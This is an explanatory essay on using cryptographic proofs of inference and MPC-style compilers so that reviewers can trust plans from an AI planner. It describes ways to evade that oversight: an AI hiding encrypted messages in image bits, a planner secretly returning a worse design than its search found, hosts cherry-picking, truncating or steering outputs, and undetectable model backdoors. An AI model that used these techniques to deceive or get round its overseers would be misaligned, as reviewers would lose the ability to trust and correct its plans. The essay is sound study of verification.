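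The two verifiers check the proof with linear queries, weighted sums of the numbers in the statement and the proof. Each verifier computes the weighted sum of her own shares, and the two results add up to the answer. This keeps the data private and needs no commitments or ciphers.

Such a proof can be very short when each step to be checked is a simple formula such as a product. Suppose Bob wants to prove that u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = z, and that Alice and Carol hold shares of all five numbers. Let u = (2, 5), v = (3, 4) and z = 26. (The real protocol uses arithmetic in a finite field, but ordinary numbers show the idea.)

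Bob draws a straight line through the two values of u, so that u(1) = 2 and u(2) = 5, which gives u(t) = 3t − 1. The same method gives v(t) = t + 2. Their product g(t) is quadratic, so three values determine it. Bob sends shares of g(1) = 6, g(2) = 20 and g(3) = 40. Alice and Carol check that g(1) + g(2) = 26. They then pick a random point, say t = 10. From their shares of g, u and v, they can compute shares of g(10) = 348, u(10) = 29 and v(10) = 12. They still have to check that 29 × 12 = 348.

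This step replaces two products with one. If z had been wrong, Bob would have had to send values of a false quadratic, which can agree with the true one at most two points. In a large field, a random t would almost certainly expose him. For longer lists, Bob draws a line between each entry in the first half and its counterpart in the second, and the parties repeat the step until one product is left. A million products take 20 steps with three numbers each. At the end, the parties must mask the last pair of numbers with random values, because the pair would otherwise reveal something about Bob's data.

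The method works only if the honest verifiers' shares determine everyone else's. An accomplice of Bob's among the verifiers may lie about a share, but with an honest majority the others can tell that it is inconsistent with theirs. When Alice is alone with Bob, her shares don't determine his, so he could change his own to make a false proof succeed.

In 2021, Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues found a way around this in *Sublinear GMW-Style Compiler for MPC with Preprocessing*, for protocols in which a dealer hands out random values before the run, as with the triples above. For every wire with value x, the dealer knows a random mask r, and all the parties learn x − r during the run. The dealer and any one honest party can therefore determine x together, so the dealer can serve as the missing honest verifier. The dealer has to leave before the inputs arrive, but everything it would say depends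 only on random values, so it can compute its messages and commit to them in advance. Alice and Bob can also replace the dealer with a secure protocol of their own.

The compiler works only for semi-honest protocols in which the values have this masked form and anything a cheater does amounts to adding errors to the wires of the circuit. Genkin and colleagues found that several simple protocols meet the second condition, and Boyle and colleagues note that most standard semi-honest protocols with preprocessing meet both. The parties run the protocol without tags and check the whole computation with a single distributed proof.

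This makes a large difference to storage. For a circuit with a million AND gates and a cheating probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, tags require each party to store on the order of 40 million extra bits during the run. With the compiler, the extra storage and communication both grow with the logarithm of the circuit size. Each doubling of the circuit therefore adds about the same amount, and a circuit a thousand times larger is only about ten doublings. Without a trusted dealer, however, n parties need roughly 4 + 2n secure multiplications per gate to prepare the additional random values, or about eight million for Alice and Bob on this circuit. They must also know the circuit when they prepare these values, whereas ordinary triples work for any circuit.

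### The price on one benchmark

In 2017, Wang and colleagues timed several of these approaches under the same conditions, with two parties on Amazon EC2 c4.8xlarge machines connected by a local network. They measured one AES encryption and one evaluation of SHA-256, a standard hash function with a larger circuit. All the protocols for malicious parties limit a cheater's chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰. Times are in milliseconds and include preparation, and factors are relative to the semi-honest protocol.

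| Protection against cheating | AES | Factor | SHA-256 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (semi-honest garbled circuit) | 2.1 | 1 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Randomly opened garbled gates | 104.26 | 50 | 654.1 | 68 |
| Randomly opened garbled circuits | 42 | 20 | 434 | 45 |
| Authenticated garbling | 16.61 | 8 | 157 | 16 |
| Randomly opened circuits, average over 1,024 runs | 6.4 | 3 | 56.4 | 6 |
| Authenticated garbling, average over 1,024 runs | 6.66 | 3 | 84.8 | 9 |

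The single-run times leave out the first few oblivious transfers, which the parties use to generate all the others with little computation. Those first transfers take about 20 milliseconds in every protocol. If Alice and Bob run a protocol only once, to encrypt a single block, they wait about 22 milliseconds if they trust each other to follow the rules and about 37 if they don't.

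## The proposal for an AI planner, stated as an argument

The compiler lets Alice accept a message that she cannot judge by looking at it, because Bob proves that he computed it by the agreed rule. People who review plans from an AI system may also be unable to judge them by looking, since a plan can have thousands of steps or rest on science that the reviewers do not know. Under the proposal, they would accept such a plan only with a proof that it came from an approved procedure, meaning an exact computation that they have approved for producing plans.

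### The informed oversight problem

The proposal is motivated by a problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls informed oversight. Suppose an overseer, B, rewards the outputs of an AI system, A. If B cannot tell a good output from a bad one, it has to reward both equally, so A's training does not favour the good one. B can have this problem even if it is more intelligent than A, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of a system that is supposed to write original novels but rewords an existing one. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but the overseer does not know which book to compare.

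In their harder example, A makes pictures of cats. The lowest-order bits of each picture should be random, but A could use them to send a third system, C, a message encrypted under C's public key. Encrypted text looks random to anyone without the private key, so B cannot tell which pictures contain messages, however clever it is.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, reduces this to a problem about strings. A may output any string except the hash of 111 followed by some short string x. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are infeasible to invert, so B cannot check whether A obeyed. The intended method is to draw the string at random. If x has at most 100 bits, there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ forbidden strings among the 2²⁵⁶ possible ones, so a random draw practically never hits one.

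jessicat mentions getting A to act in a provably random manner, and the coin toss with commitments does this if A and B toss for every bit of the string. B can then trust the string because of how it was produced, even though B can't check the string itself. But jessicat doubts that the idea extends to problems much different from this one. "Draw at random" is a single instruction, and anyone can see why it is safe, but nobody has such an instruction for writing a novel.

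On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it. If they reject everything they do not understand, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do. Approving is also risky because, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

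### Making, evaluating and carrying out plans

The proposal only makes sense if the plan exists as a separate document before anyone acts on it. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, recommends organizing AI work this way instead of building one agent that both plans and acts. Generative models produce many plans from prompts and random seeds, independent critics help to select one, and other systems carry it out in small steps. A single model could fill several of these roles. Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection, which would rule out Christiano's accelerator. The proof is for reviewers who would still like the option of accepting such a plan.

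In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposes a related scheme, though he has since called the draft largely outdated. (davidad is the online name of a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency.) People first build a model of the world and a description of what they want, with help from AI services. A planner then uses only this model and description, and a review process decides whether to deploy the result. He notes that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and he trusts them even less to evaluate plans.

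In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) put the check later, after the planner has proposed an action. The planner can only propose actions. A gateway allows or denies each one, a separate component holds the only credentials for changing anything, and a recorder keeps a signed log. Rhodes and Kang limit the damage the planner can do instead of trying to certify it, because a document it reads can corrupt its behaviour without any visible change in the planner itself.

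### The counterparts

The following table matches the parts of the compiled protocol with those of the planner's situation.

| Compiled protocol | AI planner |
|---|---|
| Protocol Π | The approved procedure |
| Party that has to prove its messages | The planner or whoever runs it, depending on the procedure |
| Private input x | The model's weights |
| Random tape r | The random seed that selects one of the possible outputs |
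| Messages received, m₁, …, mₜ | The prompt, documents and tool results |
| Message m | The plan |
| Verifier | The reviewers, or software that checks proofs for them |
| The verifier's own private input | No counterpart, since the reviewers usually have no secret to protect from the planner |
| A party's freedom to choose its input | No counterpart, since the reviewers have to approve the weights |
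| The function that a trusted mediator would compute | No general counterpart, since nobody can define the right plan for every request |

For a planner that consists of one neural network, the statement to prove looks much like Bob's:

∃ W, r, ρ, ω : c_W = Com(W; ρ) and c_r = Com(r; ω) and p = Run(W, r, q).

Here W is the weights, r the seed, q everything the planner has read and p the plan. The random strings ρ and ω open the two commitments, and Run is the public code that runs the network.

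The last two rows of the table matter most. Goldreich's compiler lets Bob commit to any input he likes, because Π has to be safe for every input. But a network's weights determine almost everything it does, so a proof that *some* weights produce the plan would be useless. The lack of a specified function from requests to good plans is a deeper problem, because without one there is no trusted mediator to compare the procedure with. If reviewers could write that function down, they would hardly need the planner's judgement.

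### Four meanings of "approved procedure"

What the proof would tell the reviewers of the accelerator depends on which procedure they have approved. There are at least four candidates.

1. *Running a fixed model on a stated prompt.* A proof of inference shows that a particular committed network, given this prompt and seed, outputs this design. In the scheme of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a commitment to the weights goes into a public repository after training, and clients check the server's later answers against it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) extends the idea to an agent that works over many turns. Each turn gets a proof that also covers the earlier ones and the origin of the outside responses that the agent used.
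2. *Using a model from a stated training run.* The reviewers also want a proof of training, which shows that the weights came from an approved training method and approved data. Combined with a proof of inference, this links the accelerator design back to the data.
3. *Searching with an approved world model and objective.* The algorithm tries out designs in a model of the physics and returns the one that scores best. MuZero, a game-playing program that davidad cites, also keeps planning separate from its model of the game, but its developers did not train that model to be readable. He wants a world model that people understand as well as they understand existing science. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of such approaches, which combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both.
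4. *Reasoning in steps that people can follow.* The design has to result from an argument that the reviewers understand. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the open-agency approach as building more transparent agents out of components that are still black boxes. People could then follow what passes between the components, though not what happens inside them.

The fourth candidate, "an argument that people can follow", does not quite fit the proposal because it is not an exact computation, so there is no Π to write into a proof. Reviewers who can follow the argument can judge it by reading it. They would only need a proof that the argument they see is the one that led to the plan.

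### Who could deviate

Bob is dangerous because he can replace the program for Π with another. A neural network can't depart from its weights, because its weights, input and seed determine its output. It therefore follows the procedure exactly, whether the plan is good or harmful. If the approved procedure is to run a fixed model, the one who could cheat is whoever runs the machine.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats this host as fully malicious. It can swap the model, alter the inputs, invent outputs, suppress them or pass on only the ones it likes. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Anchuri and colleagues point to a more ordinary motive: a provider can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A provider may also serve customers a biased model and switch to an unbiased one during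 an audit.

A proof of inference is useful against such a host, but it does not solve the informed oversight problem, where the planner itself is not trusted. In the example of the copied novel, the proof fails if the host pastes in someone else's book and claims that the model wrote it, but succeeds if the model reworded the book, because its weights did compute that output from the prompt.

If the reviewers have approved a training run, the developer could also deviate, for instance by adding undisclosed data before committing to the weights.

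With an explicit search, the planner itself could depart from what it was told to do. Suppose its instructions are to generate 10,000 accelerator designs, simulate each in the approved world model and return the best. A trained network in charge of this search could return the 37th-best design, and the reviewers could not tell by looking at it. The network is now in Bob's position, because its instructions are one thing and what it computes is another. A proof that covered all 10,000 simulations and the comparison of their scores would expose the substitution. (If ordinary software runs the search, it cannot depart from its code any more than a network can from its weights, and the host is again the only suspect.)

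A planner that has to explain its plan could also deviate by giving a readable argument that has little to do with how the planner arrived at it.

### Who needs secrecy

In Goldreich's compiler, Bob's proofs have to be zero-knowledge because his input is private. Reviewers who have the weights, the seed and everything the planner read could rerun the model and compare the results. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses this as its basic check. Rhodes and Kang list what someone has to record for a rerun: the versions of the planner and the model, its memory, the policies and tool descriptions in force, the random seeds and every outside response. If the reviewers may see all of this and have enough compute to rerun the model, they need no cryptographic proof.

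One obstacle is that a developer may not want to reveal the weights. Grigor and colleagues add that the host also has proprietary prompts and access keys for other services to protect. They assume a verifier who follows the protocol but would like to learn these secrets, so the verifier is the semi-honest party and the proofs need to be zero-knowledge.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The clients in Anchuri and colleagues' setting do not have the hardware to run a large model, so they need a check that takes much less computation than running it, even if nothing is secret. Their protocol is not zero-knowledge, since the server reveals some of the values inside the network. In the original compiler, saving computation was no reason to use proofs, because Alice and Bob both had to be able to run Π anyway.

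The reviewers could also hire an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights. The auditor would rerun the model in confidence and report whether the plan matched. The auditor is again a trusted mediator, and if both sides accept one, they don't need the cryptography. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* includes a partial version of this arrangement, in which a replay service reruns the model. A short proof then shows that the new output agrees closely enough with the old one, without revealing either. The proof does not show that the declared model produced the new output, so the verifier has to trust the replay service for that.

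### The argument in numbered premises

The proposal rests on three premises.

1. Someone can state the procedure exactly and prove, at an affordable cost, that a plan came from running it.
2. Neither the planner nor its host can influence what goes into the procedure, including the weights, the prompt, the documents and the random seed.
3. The procedure is safe when the planner and its host follow it.

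Therefore, the reviewers can rely on a plan that comes with a valid proof.

The argument has the same two steps as Goldreich's. The first two premises imply that the reviewers could have produced a proved plan themselves by running the procedure on untampered inputs. This corresponds to his theorem that the compiler holds a malicious party to Π. The second premise serves the same purpose as his input commitments and coin generation, but has to be stricter about inputs. The third premise corresponds to the security of Π against parties who follow it, which cryptographers prove separately for each protocol.

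The conclusion covers only the plans that reach the reviewers. Grigor and colleagues do not guarantee that any output arrives, since a host can always withhold it, as Bob can always abort. If the reviewers let the host start again with a new seed whenever a plan fails to arrive, the host can keep withholding plans until it gets one it likes, as Bob could with the joint coin.

All three premises have to refer to the same procedure, and the choice of procedure affects them differently. If the procedure is to run a fixed model, it is easy to state exactly, which helps the first premise. But the third premise then amounts to the claim that the model's plans are safe, and the reviewers wanted a proof because they could not tell whether the plans were safe. If the procedure is a search with an approved world model and objective, the reviewers can examine both before approving them, but someone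 first has to build a world model good enough to plan with. It would be a mistake to support the first premise with proofs of inference for a neural network and the third with the merits of a transparent search, because the proof and the safety argument would then be about different procedures.

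## Can a planner's computation be proved exactly and affordably?

The first premise is easiest to test on the simplest of the four procedures, running a fixed language model on a stated prompt. The proof has to cover every arithmetic step, and a large model takes billions of steps for each token, the word or word fragment that it reads or writes. Still, a neural network suits such proofs better than a cipher such as AES, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, while AES scrambles bits and bytes in ways that are awkward to describe with equations. By November 2026, researchers could prove runs of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. This took roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model over the same text on the same kind of GPU.

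### How a proof of inference works

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves how a model computed a whole reply, including how it chose each token. The host first commits to the weights using a Merkle tree. It hashes the weights in small blocks, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The root fixes every weight, and the host can later show that a block belongs to the tree by revealing one neighbouring hash per level.

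During a run, the host records all the intermediate results, called the trace, and commits to them too. The verifier can then check equations between the recorded numbers instead of running the model. But for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, the trace has about 600 billion numbers, so checking the equations one by one would save no work. The verifier has to test a huge number of equations at once, at a few random points.

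The equations hold modulo a prime p, which in Sable is about 2.1 billion, so that each number fits into a single machine word. This could let a host cheat. If p were 101, the host could claim that 60 × 2 = 19, because 120 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by 101. Every equation therefore needs bounds that keep both sides below p.

Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights B to get C. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the host claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a claim without multiplying A by B. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 5), and compares A(Br) with Cr.

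1. Br = (5·2 + 6·5, 7·2 + 8·5) = (40, 54).
2. A(Br) = (1·40 + 2·54, 3·40 + 4·54) = (148, 336).
3. Cr = (19·2 + 22·5, 43·2 + 50·5) = (148, 336).

The two results agree, as they always do when C is correct. If the host had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first entry of Cr would have been 153. Some wrong matrices do pass for a particular r. For example, a first row of (24, 20) also gives 148. A host that knew r in advance could choose such a matrix, so the verifier must pick r after the host has committed to C. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/p.

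For 2-by-2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. For n-by-n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. With n = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications for the check and 125 billion for the product.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, including the weights. The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, avoids this by extending each matrix along straight lines. If the rows of A are numbered 0 and 1, the line through them gives (7, 8) at row 3. In the same way, column 2 of B is (7, 9), and the entry of C at row 3 and column 2 is 121. If C is the correct product, the usual row-times-column rule also holds for these extended rows and columns, and here 7·7 + 8·9 = 121.

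The host has to show that these two products add up to 121. It merges them into one product with the step from the distributed proofs above, using the lines 7 + t and 7 + 2t. The host sends three values of the lines' product, and then the verifier picks a random t, say 10. The host's values imply that the product there is 459, which is 17 × 27, so the host still has to show that the lines reach 17 and 27 at t = 10.

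The 27 is a weighted sum of entries of B, and the host proves it against its commitment to the weights. The 17 is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. These are the previous layer's outputs, so the 17 becomes the claim to prove about the previous layer, just as 121 was the claim about this one. The proof works backwards from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier knows.

Between the matrix products, a network rounds numbers, takes exponentials and applies other non-linear functions that have no short equation. For these, the two sides agree on a table of permitted inputs and their outputs, and the host proves that every input-output pair in the trace appears in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million rows.

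To see how that proof works, suppose that each row is just one number, the table is 1, 2, 3, and the trace uses the 2 twice and the 3 once. The host commits to these counts, the verifier picks a random X, and they check that

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 0/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3).

If the trace contained a 4, the left side would gain a term 1/(X − 4), and no counts on the right could balance it at more than a few values of X. But p copies of 1/(X − 4) add up to zero modulo p, so a host that used the same false entry p times would go undetected. A run of 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, enough for this to happen. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about a billion, which is less than p.

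Finally, the host replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything the host has sent so far. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, according to Solberg's comparison. Later designs prove a model in parts. The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves small segments and merges the proofs into one, whose size and checking time stay constant. It can reportedly support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. NanoZK, from March 2026, proves each layer separately, and checking one layer takes 24 milliseconds, according to dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026). Separate proofs must also be linked, because otherwise a host could prove the first half of the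 network on one prompt and the second half on another.

FlashProve followed on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check which model answered them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. On a single H100, a data-centre GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The host also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but can use that commitment for roughly 16 million requests.

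This is a large improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, which take about nine seconds at FlashProve's rate. Solberg puts the systems on one scale by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and of parameters in use:

| System | Parameters in use | Tokens | Time (seconds) | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
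|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | 803 | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 223 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 | 0.69 | No |

Some of the progress since zkLLM comes from faster GPUs. Sable also needs less computation because it does not hide the weights. Each proof leaks a little information about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

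The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the windows of text that FlashProve processes. It handles 24 requests together, and their windows contain 24,576 tokens in total, which take 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only the *one* output token that follows its window, so FlashProve checks one token every nine seconds. In another setting, it checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports no measurable difference in speed between the settings, which makes sense because the proof has to work through the whole window anyway.

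A plan of one million tokens fills 977 windows. If each proof checks every token in its window, one H100 needs about two and a half hours to generate the proofs, which take up 18 GB. Checking them one after another at 17 seconds each would take 4.6 hours. But a single thread needs only 21 seconds per proof, so reviewers with 24 threads should check 24 proofs at a time. They would finish all 977 in about a quarter of an hour if the threads do not slow each other down.

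FlashProve cannot handle a context of more than 1,024 tokens, so that plan would consist of 977 unrelated texts. For every token to depend on the 1,024 before it, each would need its own window and proof. A million proofs would take 108 days on one H100 and fill 19 TB, and the model would still have only about the last 750 words of its plan in context.

Sable can handle longer texts, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of proving a coherent plan. Its proof took 253 seconds for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. The total number of tokens is the same, but attention, the part of the work that compares each token with earlier ones, grows with the square of the sequence length. Based on the two timings, attention accounts for about 193 of the 398 seconds. For a sequence of a million tokens, attention would take 8.3 days and everything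 else three and a half hours. At the 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour that Solberg uses, the proof would cost about 500 dollars.

A 500-dollar proof would be affordable for something like the plan for a particle accelerator. Memory is the harder limit at present, since a sequence of 32,000 tokens was too much for Sable's 96 GB GPU. The price also rises quickly if the approved procedure is a search, because to show that a plan is the best of 10,000 drafts, the host has to prove the computation behind the other 9,999 as well.

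The usual overhead figures make the proofs look somewhat worse than they are. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and 94 times at the heaviest load. As Ticong notes, these figures compare proving with reading a prompt. A model reads much faster than it writes because it can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. The proof can also process all the tokens at once, since the reply already exists. In Solberg's tests with Qwen3-32B, a proof of 4,096 tokens takes 122 seconds. At the speeds he measured, writing that many tokens would take 154 seconds for a single user. If the GPU serves 32 users at once, each reply's share is about 10 seconds, so the proof takes about 12 times as much GPU time as the writing.

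### Integers and floating-point numbers

The cost figures all apply to models that calculate with integers, but companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add in a different order depending on its software and how many other requests it is processing. If the rounding changes which token gets the highest score, every later token may change.

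So the weights, the prompt and the seed do not fully determine an ordinary server's output. This is a serious problem for the analogy with Goldreich's compiler, which needs an exact rule Π for the next message and relies on honest parties always passing verification. With floating-point arithmetic, an honest host could run the right model and still be unable to prove it.

FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with an integer version that rounds in a fixed way. FlashProve's integer model picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another, and Sable's does so at almost 14 per cent. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is to be expected, because fewer than one in a thousand replies of 100 tokens would match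 throughout if each token independently had a 6.8 per cent chance of differing.

The cleanest solution is to serve the integer model itself. The proof then covers exactly the model that users get, though with some loss of quality. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. This loss seems acceptable for a planner, provided that the reviewers test and approve the integer version itself. If they test the original instead, they will have approved a different model from the one in use.

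The alternative is to keep the ordinary model and accept replies that come close enough. FlashProve's looser test allows tokens that are not the integer model's first choice, within limits the user can set. With an exact test, only one reply to a given prompt can pass. If the looser test allows two tokens at 50 positions in a plan, it may accept up to 2⁵⁰ different plans, about a quadrillion. A host could then pick the one it liked best, or have another model write the plan and adjust it until it passed. Ticong therefore warns that a pass does not establish how the text was produced. Two acceptable tokens may also differ in meaning, since "open" and "close" could both be plausible next words in an instruction about a valve.

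A proof can be exact about the arithmetic and still leave out something that matters to a plan. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the host has cut short. If the last step of a plan is to close a valve, the host can omit that step and the proof will still pass. Sable's proof covers the rule for when the model stops, and it can also cover sampling from a seed that the host did not choose.

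In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to integer versions for another reason. If an honest host sometimes fails to produce a proof, the failures leak information about secret values inside the network, and someone who sends enough requests could learn from the pattern. Song instead commits to the trace of the ordinary floating-point run and checks each block of the computation separately. Each check starts from the values the server actually used, so the permitted rounding errors stay small instead of building up from layer to layer. To limit the amount of proving work, however, Song checks only a random sample of the blocks.

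### Cheaper checks and what they rely on

Anchuri and colleagues also rely on sampling. Their server commits to the trace and then opens a few values along random paths through the network. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives a weaker guarantee. If a fraction σ of the possible checks would fail, k random checks find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. A host that secretly runs a smaller model would fail most of the possible checks. Even with σ = 0.5, 20 random checks would all miss the substitution only about once in a million times.

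A host that wants to change a plan can be much more selective. If it runs the right model throughout and replaces only one word at the end, perhaps one check in a million would fail, and 1,000 random checks would miss the change 99.9 per cent of the time. Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, a host can replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch hosts that save money, and explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the full computation. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against someone who needs to tamper with only one plan, though it works well against a company that cheats thousands of customers to cut costs.

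Rerunning the model checks every step, but the reviewers need the weights, the full context and the seed, or have to trust someone who has them. They can also have two hosts run the model and compare the results. If the hosts disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the range to find the first step where their traces differ, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps, and then recomputes only that step. At least one host has to be honest, because two that collude can agree on a false result. The hosts also need to round numbers the same way, or they will disagree even when both are honest.

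Attested hardware avoids the rounding problem because it does not check the arithmetic, so the model can use floating-point numbers and random sampling as usual. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement about it with a built-in key. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips can already show in this way that nobody has tampered with the running code. But the reviewers have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip has to withstand attacks by a host that has physical access to it. Song adds that the method depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

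| Method | What the reviewers have to trust | What a dishonest host may still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | Anything the proved statement leaves out |
| Sampled checks | The same, and that the host cannot predict the samples | Changes that affect only a few values |
| Rerunning | An honest party with the weights, context and seed | Differences small enough to pass as rounding |
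| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer and its protection against tampering | Anything, if it can extract the key |

Even a full proof can be trusted only if the program that checks it is correct. FlashProve's developers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also used Lean to write a slow checking program as a reference. Help Net Security reports that the fast checking program gave the same results as the reference on every test, but that the developers do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same thing.

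A full proof is worth producing when the developer will not show anyone the weights and the reviewers do not trust the chips, as might happen between rival governments.

### Agents that make many calls

A planning agent calls its model many times. Between calls, ordinary software called the scaffold runs tools, stores notes and selects what goes into the next prompt. Suppose the first call produces a warning that a magnet will overheat, and the second produces the accelerator plan. If the scaffold leaves the warning out of the second prompt, both calls still have valid proofs, because each proof shows only that the model produced this output from this prompt, not where the prompt came from. Similarly, before Bob committed to his input, he could use one value at the first gate and another at the second.

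The proof therefore also has to cover how the scaffold built each prompt from earlier outputs and tool results, and show that no call is missing. The chained proofs in *Binding Agent ID* are one way to link the calls. The scaffold does far less computing than the model, so including it should add little computation to the proof, but someone has to commit to its code in advance. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that a possible agreement between governments could require developers to commit to their scaffolds as well as their models.

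Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* illustrates why the system around a model matters. Anthropic's training aimed to make its model Fable open about its own limits, but the surrounding system steered it away from that openness on certain questions about developing advanced language models. After public criticism, Anthropic changed the system so that it visibly passes such questions to another model. Steering a model this way can leave its weights unchanged, for example if the system adds a hidden instruction to the prompt. The approved weights then still produce the reply, and a proof exposes the change only if the statement being proved fixes the whole prompt.

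Memory causes a similar difficulty. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, an agent may have a second model summarize the older part, then continue from that summary. The first version of Song's system does not cover such summaries. The host could also commit to the second model and prove its runs, but this would take more computation.

Repeated calls alone can make proving slow. If an agent makes 200 calls with 50,000 tokens each, its model processes ten million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, proving this would take 25 hours, even without the extra work for long contexts. If the agent only ever adds to its context, one long proof can cover all the calls, so the host has to prove each token only once. But if the scaffold shortens or edits the context, the model has to reprocess everything after the change, and the host has to prove that computation too.

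The last gap is that a proof of the model's calls doesn't show that the agent's tools worked correctly. If the agent runs a physics simulation, the simulator needs its own proof, and since it probably uses floating-point numbers, that proof would face the same rounding problem. Other tools report facts about the world, which no proof about a computation can establish. If a sensor reports the magnet's temperature as 20 degrees when it is 80, the agent can process the 20 exactly as the procedure prescribes, and every proof will be valid.

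## Who fixes the planner's weights, inputs and random choices?

A proof of inference shows that a plan follows from particular weights, a prompt and a random seed. A host that could freely choose any of these could often get the plan it wanted and still prove every step. The second premise of the proposal therefore requires that neither the planner nor its host can influence them. Goldreich's compiler uses input commitments and coin generation to prevent such influence, except that Bob may still choose his own input. The reviewers of an AI planner can't allow the same freedom in choosing the weights.

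### Weights with a hidden backdoor

The developer determines the weights by training the model, and should commit to them before the reviewers send a request. Otherwise, after seeing the request, it could train a model that answers that one harmfully and behaves well on all others. The commitment stops the developer from changing the weights later, but they may have been bad from the start, and even reviewers who can inspect every weight may be unable to tell whether they were.

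Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for some simple networks. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details in it. It can then sell this service to applicants whom the bank would refuse. The bank cannot efficiently detect the backdoor, even if it has all the weights and the training data. (An AI critic that accepts or rejects plans is also a classifier, so a similar backdoor in a critic would be useful to a dishonest host.)

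The company can do this while using the agreed training method and data. The result applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by random weights, adds up the products and takes the cosine of the sum. The random weights stay fixed. Training only sets how much each cosine counts towards a final score, and the sign of that score is the decision.

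Suppose there are two units, and for one loan application their sums are 0 and one sixth of a full turn, so their cosines are 1 and 0.5. If training has given the cosines the factors 2 and −5, the score is 2 × 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the classifier refuses the loan. But the company has a secret key, a list of small changes to the input. It drew the random weights so that adding the key shifts every sum by about half a turn, plus or minus some full turns. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the cosines become −1 and −0.5, the score becomes +0.5, and the classifier approves the loan. The same key works for every application, whatever factors training produces.

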